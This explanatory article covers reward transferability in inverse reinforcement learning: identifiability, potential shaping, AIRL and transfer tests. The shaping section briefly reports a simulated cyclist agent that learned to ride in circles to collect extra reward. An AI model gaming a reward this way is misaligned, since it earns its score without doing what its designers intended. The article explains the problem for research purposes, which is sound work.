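# Reward transferability: why learned rewards can fail when an environment's dynamics change

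## What is a learned reward, and why would anyone move it to a new environment?

Reward transferability is the degree to which a reward function learned from an agent's behaviour in one environment still produces the right behaviour in another. It is studied in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead supplies the reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total.

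Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the best way of controlling a system reveals the cost that the controller is minimising. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version in 1998. Learning a reward is appealing partly because it is very hard to write one by hand that no algorithm could maximise in some unintended way. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the examples of grasping an object safely and always speaking politely, and suggest learning the reward from demonstrations of the task done well.

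### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of the theory uses one model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed.

For example, a cyclist's commute might have three states: home, level crossing and work. At home she can take the road or the hill path. Half the time, the road brings her to work in one step. The other half, she meets a lowered barrier at the crossing, waits one step, and then arrives. The path always brings her to work in one step, but it is steep. Arriving gives her a reward of 10, the climb gives her a reward of −2, and nothing else gives any reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

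A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows the policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy after that. The two fit together in the Bellman equation, where s′ is the next state and E the average over where the dynamics may lead:

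Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

At the crossing the cyclist is one step from work, so V is 10 there. From home, the road is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 and the path is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so her optimal policy is to take the road.

### Why the reward and not a copy of the behaviour

Someone who wanted a machine to commute like the cyclist could skip the reward and copy her choices, a method known as behavioural cloning. The clone takes the road every day. Suppose the railway then changes its timetable so that a lowered barrier stays down for another step with probability 0.9. Being at the crossing is now worth only about 5.3, so taking the road from home is worth about 7.4, while taking the path is still worth 8. The clone keeps taking the road, but a machine that had her reward would redo the calculation and switch to the path, as she would.

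Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the first IRL algorithms and called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line when explaining how a self-driving car might learn from human drivers. The hope that rewards will transfer also motivates current work. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider drivers who give demonstrations on a closed test track, while the learned policy has to work on city streets. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say more cautiously than Ng and Russell that a reward can "in principle" transfer, whereas a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from.

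Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and Cao and colleagues refer to it by name. In 1976, Robert Lucas pointed out that the statistical models then used to judge economic policy were built from people's decision rules, which people revise when the policy changes. The historical link between inflation and unemployment, for instance, might vanish once a central bank tried to exploit it. A forecaster therefore needs to model whatever stays fixed when policy changes, which for Lucas meant things like preferences and technology. In IRL, the reward is supposed to stay fixed when the environment's dynamics change.

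Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action, while other authors let it depend on the next state as well. Within a single environment the choice makes no difference, because one can always replace the rewards for the possible next states with their average. But that average depends on the dynamics. Waiting at the crossing gives the cyclist an average reward of 10 under the old timetable and 1 under the new one, though her tastes have not changed.

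### What an expert's choices reveal

If the cyclist is perfectly optimal, watching her reveals very little about her reward. She takes the road every morning, so an observer can conclude only that the road is at least as good as the path. Even an observer who already knows that arriving is worth 10, and is unsure only about the cost of the climb, learns just that it is at least 0.5. Costs of 2 and 5 both fit, but after the timetable change she should take the path if the cost is 2 and stay on the road if it is 5.

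An observer who knows nothing beforehand has an even harder problem. A reward that is the same at every step, whatever happens, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell saw this degeneracy as a key issue from the start. They proposed a heuristic that picks the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the expert's own reward may not have this property.

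Most of the theory since then has assumed a different kind of expert. An entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) − λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

The number λ sets the size of the bonus. In each state such an expert trades the average of Q against the entropy of her choice, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The best compromise has a closed form:

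π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Every action now has positive probability, and better actions are more likely. As λ shrinks towards zero, the expert becomes optimal again. V and Q here include the randomness bonus, so they differ slightly from the plain versions above.

With λ = 1, the cyclist's two options at home are still worth 9.5 and 8, and the formula predicts that she takes the road on about 82 per cent of mornings and the path on the other 18. These frequencies carry far more information than "always the road" did, because they show how much worse the path is. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5, exactly the gap between the two action values. An observer who knows that arriving is worth 10 and that only the climb is in doubt can now work out that the climb subtracts 2. The frequencies do not reveal the level V(s), because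 it cancels when one compares two actions in the same state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe this assumption as a model of bounded rationality. It is surely closer to human behaviour than perfect optimisation, but it is still very simple. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated by the standard models of the expert. They also proved that none of the three standard models (perfect optimality, this one, and the closely related Boltzmann rationality) is robust to a wrong guess about the discount factor or the dynamics. Cao and colleagues assume in addition that the observer knows λ. These conditions are favourable to the observer, so any ambiguity that remains under them is unlikely to go away when the expert is a real person.

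### Potential shaping

One ambiguity remains, and researchers found it while working on another problem. Agents learn slowly when rewards come late and rarely, so engineers often add extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These extra rewards can teach the agent badly wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the extra reward on every lap.

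Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the "potential", to each state, and add to the reward of every transition the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Along a trajectory, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the discounted terms cancel and only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains after T steps. The first term goes to zero as T grows, provided that Φ is bounded, and the second depends only on where the agent started. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) concludes that the total discounted reward changes by the same amount whatever the agent does, under any dynamics.

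According to Klassen's slides, shaping lowers both Q and V by Φ(s) for every policy. The entropy-regularised expert's choices depend only on Q − V, so shaping doesn't change them either.

Suppose the crossing gets a potential of 5, and home and work get 0. Reaching the crossing now earns a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going on from there to work earns 5 instead of 10. The road from home is still worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4.5 + 0.9 × 5) = 9.5. The new reward therefore predicts the same 82 and 18 per cent, but anyone who read it as a description of the cyclist's motives would conclude that she likes level crossings.

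The 1999 paper also contains a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the MDP. Any other change makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. But when an observer has watched an expert in only one environment, the dynamics are fixed, and other changes to the reward may go unnoticed.

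### The meaning of "identified up to"

Results in this field usually take the form "the data identify the reward up to" something, in the same sense that a derivative determines a function up to a constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define this precisely in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A data source determines the reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. The definition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more demonstrations of the same kind does not shrink the set.

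The size of the set varies widely. Identifying a reward up to a constant leaves one number unknown, and that number never affects which policy is best. If the reward is identified only up to potential shaping, there is one unknown number per state, or a thousand in an environment with a thousand states. The constant is a special case of shaping, since giving every state the same potential shifts all rewards equally. For an entropy-regularised expert in a single environment, the reward is identified roughly up to potential shaping, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms in a very general setting.

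Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use, we don't need to know which one is true. This holds for predicting the cyclist under the old timetable, but it may not hold when the reward is moved to a new environment.

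### Two definitions of transfer

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a learning algorithm and a strict standard for learned rewards. They call a learned reward "disentangled" with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The standard is pass-or-fail, and they left a graded version to later work.

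Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure transferability by how far the optimal policy for the learned reward falls short of the best possible policy under new dynamics, with both scored by the expert's true reward. If the shortfall is at most ε for every dynamics in a set, the learned reward is ε-transferable to that set. Leaving the randomness bonus aside, a learned reward that kept the cyclist on the road after the timetable change would have a shortfall of about 0.63, the gap between the path and the road. It would be ε-transferable for an ε of 0.7 but not for an ε of 0.5.

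When ε is zero, this is nearly equivalent to disentanglement, because an entropy-regularised expert has only one optimal policy. ε is included because nobody recovers a reward exactly from a finite number of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues use the same measure, the worst shortfall over the available dynamics.

Both definitions compare the learned reward with the true one, but the observer sees only the demonstrations. She can check that a candidate reward reproduces the 82 and 18 per cent, but she cannot check what it implies for a barrier that stays down, because no barrier did so under the old timetable. A reward that fits the data perfectly may therefore still fail to transfer, even though, by the 1999 theorem, potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics.

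## Why does a reward that explains behaviour in one environment mislead in another?

An expert's demonstrations are consistent with many rewards, which differ from one another only roughly by potential shaping. The small departure from potential shaping makes learned rewards fail when the dynamics change.

### All the rewards that fit one policy

Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of rewards that explain a given policy. They suppose that the observer knows the policy π exactly, along with the dynamics T, γ and λ. By their Theorem 1, she can then choose any function v that assigns a number to each state, and the reward

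f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

makes π the optimal policy of an entropy-regularised agent. The sum runs over the possible next states.

The formula follows from the expert's choice rule, under which λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, solving for the immediate reward gives the formula, with the expert's value function V in place of v.

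More surprisingly, v can also be any other function. If we put f and v into the equation for the value of a state, the terms in v(s′) cancel. This leaves v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), and the logarithm is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function of an agent with reward f, and Cao and colleagues prove that it is the only solution.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n numbers remain free, one per state. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the agent's preferences about its next state. The expert's choices depend on the sum of the two, so they can't be used to determine how much comes from each.

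The cyclist's 82 and 18 per cent illustrate this. If we set v to her real values (about 9.7 at home, 10 at the crossing and 0 at work), the formula returns her true rewards averaged over the next states, which are 5 for the road, 8 for the path and 10 for waiting. If we set v to 0 everywhere, it returns about −0.2 for the road, −1.7 for the path and 0 for waiting. Both rewards explain her behaviour perfectly.

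The second one is useless for transfer. When v is 0, the formula becomes f = λ log π(a|s), which does not include the dynamics. The observer has therefore learned a behavioural clone in the form of a reward, and it leads to the same policy under any dynamics. Under the new railway timetable, a machine that maximised this reward would still take the road on 82 per cent of mornings, whereas the cyclist, with her tastes unchanged, would take the path on about 65 per cent of them.

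This choice of v is realistic. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods, those in the "maximum entropy" family, in effect assume a constant value function. This treats the demonstrator as myopic, choosing each action only for its immediate reward. A constant v gives the reward λ log π plus a constant, which has the same defect.

### How averaging spoils a harmless change

Two choices of v give rewards that differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between the two functions. This resembles potential shaping, except that it uses the average potential of the next state, because f depends only on the state and the action. The observer takes that average under the old dynamics.

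In a small example, the action Left leads from the starting state to state X, the action Right leads to state Y, and the episode ends one step later. Leaving X gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and there is no randomness bonus. X therefore has value 1, Y has value 0 and the starting state has value 0.9, so the expert goes Left.

Suppose the observer learns a reward that differs from the true one by shaping with Φ = V. The learned reward is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for Left, 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for Right, 1 − 1 = 0 for leaving X, and 0 for leaving Y. This explains the expert's choice, but it does so by penalising Right instead of rewarding X.

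If the two actions now swap effects, Left leads to Y and Right leads to X. An agent with the true reward goes Right and earns 0.9. An agent with the learned reward still gets 0 for Left and −0.9 for Right, so it goes Left and earns 0 under the true reward, a shortfall of 0.9.

The observer could have kept the same shaping term as a function of the next state. Arriving at X would then give 0 and arriving at Y would give −0.9, whichever action led there. An agent with this reward correctly goes Right after the swap.

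| At the start, after the swap | Left (now leads to Y) | Right (now leads to X) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward, stored by action | 0 | −0.9 |
| Learned reward, stored by next state | −0.9 | 0 |

The 1999 theorem therefore still holds, because it covers shaping terms that depend on the state the agent actually reaches. A term averaged over one environment's dynamics acts as shaping in that environment, but in another it may be an arbitrary bonus or penalty.

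### Rewards that depend on the next state

Storing rewards by next state fixes this example, but it generally increases the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and asked which rewards then fit an expert's policy. Q depends on the reward only through its average over next states, so a change that preserves this average has no effect on the policy. They call such a change S′-redistribution. It includes any change to the rewards of transitions that cannot happen under the given dynamics.

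Their Theorem 3.3 shows that the policy of an entropy-regularised expert determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who also gives better actions exponentially more probability but doesn't include a bonus for randomness when valuing them.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 in both cases. Rewards of 10 and −10 also average 0, so no number of demonstrations can rule them out. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, these rewards average 9 − 1 = 8. Rewards of −10 and 10 fit the old data just as well, but average −8 after the change.

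Theorem 4.2 generalises this to any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any target number L(s,a) for each state and action. In every such case, there is a reward that differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution under the old dynamics, and whose average under the new dynamics equals L(s,a) wherever the two dynamics differ.

The proof needs two equations. For one state and action, write the old and new probabilities of the next states as lists p₁ and p₂, the true rewards as r₁ and the rewards we are looking for as r₂. A dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up:

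p₁ · r₂ = p₁ · r₁

p₂ · r₂ = L(s,a)

The first equation makes the new reward fit the old data, and the second makes it hit the target. The equations could conflict only if p₁ and p₂ were multiples of each other. Since both lists sum to 1, they would then be identical, but we assumed that they differ, so a solution always exists. In the example, it is r₂ = (1.25L, −1.25L), where L can be arbitrarily large. Wherever the dynamics differ, the demonstrations therefore don't constrain the learned reward's expected value under the new dynamics.

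The proof holds for any difference in the probabilities, however small. If they move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.51 and 0.49, rewards of 400 and −400 have the same effect as 10 and −10 had in the earlier example. Any guarantee for small changes in dynamics must therefore limit the size of the rewards or restrict them in some other way.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a less artificial example. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid whose edges wrap around. In the old environment the ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other actions work in the same way. In the new environment the agent never slips.

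Suppose one reward gives 1 for every kind of rightward move. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both give each leftward move the negative of the value for its mirror-image rightward move, and give 0 for moving straight up or down. On slippery ground, both rewards average 1 for the action right and −1 for the action left, so they produce the same behaviour. On dry ground, an agent maximising the first reward goes right, while one maximising the second goes left.

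Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart such rewards can be. In a given environment, their distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1, the maximum, when one reward is the exact negative of the other. Every reward that fits an entropy-regularised expert is at distance 0 from the true reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so the ambiguity does no harm there. If the dynamics differ in even one state, two rewards that fit can be at distance 1 from each other. Whatever the true reward is, some other reward fits the data equally well but is too different to transfer safely.

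### New discount factors and wrong models of the expert

Proper potential shaping is harmless when the dynamics change, but not when the discount factor γ changes, because γ appears in the shaping term. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can go from one state to another either directly or through a stop on the way. Shaping can raise the reward for reaching the stop by γX and lower the reward for leaving it by X. With the old γ, the two changes cancel. If X is 100 and γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent gains 90 for reaching the stop and loses a discounted 89 for leaving it, so the route through the stop becomes more attractive by 1. With a large enough X, that route becomes the best choice whatever the true reward was. The distance between rewards that fit the same behaviour can again reach 1, however close the two discount factors are, as long as the agent's actions affect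 where it goes.

The same mathematics applies when an observer's model of the dynamics is slightly wrong, because she then interprets the expert's behaviour as if it came from another environment. The standard models of the expert therefore do not tolerate such mistakes. Skalse and Abate add that with even an arbitrarily small mistake in the dynamics or the discount factor, no one can guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale, a value they describe as very large.

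Some other mistakes do less damage, as long as the learned reward stays in the environment where the observer learned it:

- An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert still recovers the right optimal policies if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.
- If she also wants the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, she can be wrong only about how random the expert is. The same is true if she assumes an entropy-regularised expert and misjudges λ, since this merely multiplies the reward by a positive number.
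- An observer who assumes a perfectly optimal expert cannot afford any mistake.

These tolerances for error in the observer's model of the expert disappear if the reward has to work under all dynamics, because even an exactly correct model does not then guarantee the right behaviour.

In the worst case, a small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward, because an expert who barely prefers one action behaves almost exactly like one who barely prefers the opposite. Some error is unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations. Excluding very small rewards, which Skalse and Abate considered, doesn't help because adding a large shaping term can bring a tiny reward up to any required size.

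All of these results assume that the expert discounts future reward exponentially, by the same factor γ at each step. Behavioural research suggests that people instead discount hyperbolically, at a rate that falls as the delay grows. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Skalse and Abate, IRL generally cannot recover enough about such an expert's reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

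### Comparing trajectories instead of watching an expert

Demonstrations are not the only source of information about rewards. An observer can also show a judge two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. In the usual model, the judge prefers the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two stretches and β measures how reliable the judge is.

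Such comparisons can leave much less ambiguity. In Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, a judge compares stretches of every length, including single steps and empty stretches in which nothing happens, and her answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. An empty stretch has a total reward of 0, so the odds that she prefers a single transition to nothing are exp(βR). If β = 1 and she prefers the transition 88 per cent of the time, its reward is about 2. Because she judges each outcome separately, her answers distinguish rewards of 10 and −10 from their average.

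Theorem 3.9 applies to a judge who compares only complete trajectories from the start. Her answers determine the reward except for the rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. This shaping is the original kind, which depends on the actual next state and is harmless when the dynamics change.

Even a perfect judge's ratings leave a gap, because new dynamics can make new transitions possible. In the Left/Right example, Left never led to Y before the swap, so the judge would never have rated that transition. The reward stored by next state worked after the swap only because its formula happened to give the right numbers for transitions nobody had seen.

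The assumptions are also demanding. The observer needs the exact probability of each answer, which means asking about every pair many times. The judge's mistakes must follow the exponential formula, becoming rarer as the gap between the two totals widens. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal less, because her answers would give the order of the totals but not the size of the gaps. Skalse and colleagues note that the order alone may not be enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random.

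### How much depends on the assumptions

Theorem 4.2 requires rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues explain in an appendix that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, so this ambiguity disappears. But that restriction works only if the expert's real reward has the same form. The cyclist's does not, because her average reward for waiting at the crossing falls from 10 to 1 when the timetable changes. A machine that had learned the 10 would still receive it for every step it waited at the barrier. It would value the crossing at about 53 and take the road because it would expect more reward from being held up.

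Some ambiguity remains even when the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate point out that one can combine shaping and redistribution by shaping with any potential, then replacing the shaping term with its average under the old dynamics. The resulting reward still depends only on the state and the action. These are the rewards in Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1, and the Left/Right example fails in this way. The ambiguity is smaller than before, with one free number per state, but it can still make an agent choose the wrong action.

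Theorem 4.2 also covers only which rewards fit the demonstrations, not which one an algorithm will return. Rewards of 10 and −10 fit only because they cancel exactly under the old probabilities, and an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to return them. Skalse and Abate proved that such a preference cannot by itself restore the guarantee of correct behaviour. If two possible true rewards would generate the same data, the algorithm gives the same answer for both. If they require different behaviour in the new environment, that answer must be wrong for at least one. A preference for simple rewards helps only if the expert's reward is likely to be simple, and the demonstrations cannot establish that.

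Some evidence suggests that the problem arises in practice. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) refers to earlier researchers who encountered it when they tried to transfer a recovered reward to a new environment. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) still call reward transfer unreliable for unseen combinations of dynamics and goals. Neither remark establishes how often transfer fails or which ambiguity causes the failure. The averaged shaping term seems the more likely cause, because it requires no coincidence among the rewards and follows directly from the common assumption that the expert is myopic.

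## Is one environment enough if the reward is assumed to have a simple form?

Demonstrations from one environment leave roughly one number per state undetermined in the reward. An observer who assumes the reward has a simple form has fewer unknowns, so she may be able to work them all out. The usual assumption is a state-only reward, which depends on the current state but not on the action or the next state.

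The true reward in the Left/Right example has this state-only form, because leaving X gives 1 whatever the agent does. If the expert is entropy-regularised with λ = 1, she goes Left about 71 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.9. A state-only reward gives both actions at the start the same immediate reward, so the 0.9 must come from the difference in value between X and Y. X must therefore be worth 1 more than Y, which is 0.9 after one step of discounting. An agent that has learned this correctly goes Right after the swap. The misleading reward that penalised Right is ruled out, because it gives different rewards to two actions in the same state.

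### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains a learner's policy π alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert and not from the learner:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Both g and h are functions that the algorithm has to learn. Training repeats three steps:

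1. The learner acts in the environment, and the algorithm records what it does.
2. The algorithm adjusts g and h so that D separates the expert's steps from the learner's more accurately.
3. The learner improves its policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

The reward in the third step simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises f plus a bonus for randomness. If training succeeds, the learner behaves exactly like the expert and the discriminator cannot distinguish the two. D is then one half everywhere, so f equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy.

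If f could be any function of the state and action, this result would be useless, because log π is just the behavioural clone written as a reward. Splitting f into two parts is meant to prevent this. In a deterministic environment, the expert's log π(a|s) equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V is the value function. This has the same form as f, so g can match r and h can match V. Fu and colleagues prove that they do, up to constants, if the dynamics meet a further condition. When transitions are random, f depends on the next state but log π does not, so f is only a noisy estimate of log π.

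### Which dynamics reveal a state-only reward?

The further condition is that the dynamics are decomposable, meaning that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. By Theorem 5.1, if the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy gives the right policy under all dynamics.

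The Left/Right example is not decomposable, because no state can lead to both the start and X. An observer could add 100 to the reward at the start without changing any prediction, since the agent passes through the start exactly once. If new dynamics let the agent stay there, an agent maximizing the learned reward would never leave. In an environment where every state can be reached from every other, letting the agent stay put in every state would link all the states.

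Decomposability is not enough. Cao and colleagues give the example of an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All its states are linked, but the expert has no choices to make, so her behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Having more actions doesn't help if they all do the same thing. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. An expert there acts at random even if the reward in one state is 10 higher than in all the others.

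The proof of Theorem 5.1 has a gap when transitions are random. Two state-only rewards that explain the same policy differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This difference cannot depend on the action, so the average of Φ over the next states must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that Φ itself must be the same at every possible next state, but this follows only if each action has a certain outcome. Suppose one action leads to X or Y with equal probability and another always leads to Z. If Φ is 4 at X, 6 at Y and 5 at Z, both actions have an average of 5, and the expert's behavior in this state cannot rule out these values.

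Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues supplies the exact condition. Choose any action a₀ for comparison. If some state-only reward explains the policy, behaviour identifies it up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions Φ for which

Σ (T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)) Φ(s′) = 0 for every state s and action a

In other words, the actions must differ enough in their effects that any difference in potential between states affects some choice. Corollary 4 covers two cases in which decomposability, slightly reworded, is the exact condition. Either the dynamics are deterministic, or each state offers as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

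Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different repair. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions to get a matrix P, and require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used random matrix theory to argue that large environments almost always satisfy this condition. But the single-action environment satisfies it too. Averaging discards the differences between actions, and an observer learns from those differences.

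### Does the learned reward transfer in practice?

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where only state 0 gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the learned reward produced optimal behaviour under new random dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did barely better than acting at random. Such random dynamics almost always meet the exact condition, because they give 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials.

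The second test was a small maze. During training, the agent had to go left around a wall. The experimenters then moved the wall so that the agent had to go right. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 and failed to move forward.

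In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeated the ant test with two other methods that learn state-only rewards. Their own method, f-IRL, adjusts the reward until the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. The other, maximum entropy IRL, is older. Neither has a separate shaping function like AIRL's h.

| Disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
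| Maximum entropy IRL, state-only (Ni and colleagues) | 145.5 |
| f-IRL, state-only (Ni and colleagues) | 141.1 |
| AIRL, state-only (Fu and colleagues) | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only (Fu and colleagues) | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward may depend on actions (Fu and colleagues) | −44.8 |
| Copied policy (Fu and colleagues) | −58.8 |

The three methods scored similarly, which suggests that the state-only assumption matters more than AIRL's shaping term. The assumption isn't sufficient on its own, since GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, failed even with a state-only reward, though it had also struggled on the original task. All three successful methods reached less than half the score of the true reward.

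Results also depend heavily on the algorithm that trains the policy. Ni and colleagues rebuilt AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomness. Even after extensive tuning, their version scored almost nothing on three of four ordinary imitation tasks. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that SAC imitates experts well if the policy gets several updates for each update of the discriminator, but that the resulting rewards transfer poorly. The paper tests transfer on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. The best method was to learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh data, and then train on that reward with SAC in the new environment. This nearly matched training on the true reward in all five tests.

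It is less clear why this combination works. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive an extra term that SAC's randomness bonus adds to the learned reward, but their derivation assumes an expert who maximises plain reward. The term disappears if the expert is entropy-regularised, as AIRL's theory requires. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame the unstable updates that come from reusing old data. Whichever is right, a poor score in a transfer test may result from the training rather than the ambiguity of the reward.

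Villin and colleagues assume another simple form, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Demonstrations from one environment still generally identify the weights only partly. In their 2026 experiments, the learner used more than one environment and chose which dynamics the expert should demonstrate in. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with, and the reward it learned generalised best to unseen dynamics.

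### Must a transferable reward be state-only?

Fu and colleagues also give a converse in Theorem 5.2: if the true reward is state-only, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also be state-only. As stated, this contradicts the 1999 shaping theorem, because a state-only reward with potential shaping added still transfers even though it depends on the next state.

The proof doesn't cover this case. It uses an example with three states, deterministic dynamics and no discounting, where the learned reward is potential shaping stored by action. When two actions swap effects, that reward fails as it did in the Left/Right example, but shaping stored by next state would not fail.

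AIRL's score f is a counterexample to the theorem. When h equals V, f is the true reward plus ordinary potential shaping, so it should transfer as well as g does. Restricting the reward to states is therefore a convenient way to exclude harmful shaping, but transfer doesn't require it.

### When actions have costs

Many real rewards depend on actions, because actions take effort or burn fuel. The cyclist dislikes the climb, for example, and a state-only reward cannot express this, since both the road and the path start from home. It can still fit her behaviour perfectly. The logarithm of her odds of taking the road is 1.5, and the only difference between the options that a state-only reward allows is that the road leads to the crossing half the time:

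1.5 = 0.9 × 0.5 × (V(crossing) − V(work))

The observer concludes that being at the crossing is worth about 3.3 more than being at work. She has mistaken the cyclist's dislike of hills for a liking for the crossing. Under the new timetable, an agent with this reward would expect to be rewarded at the crossing for longer, and the gap would grow to about 17.5. It would take the road on more than 99.9 per cent of mornings, whereas the cyclist would usually take the path.

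In a larger environment, an observer has some chance of noticing the mistake. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues states that a state-only reward can explain a policy only if one set of state values v accounts for every choice:

λ (log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)) v(s′)

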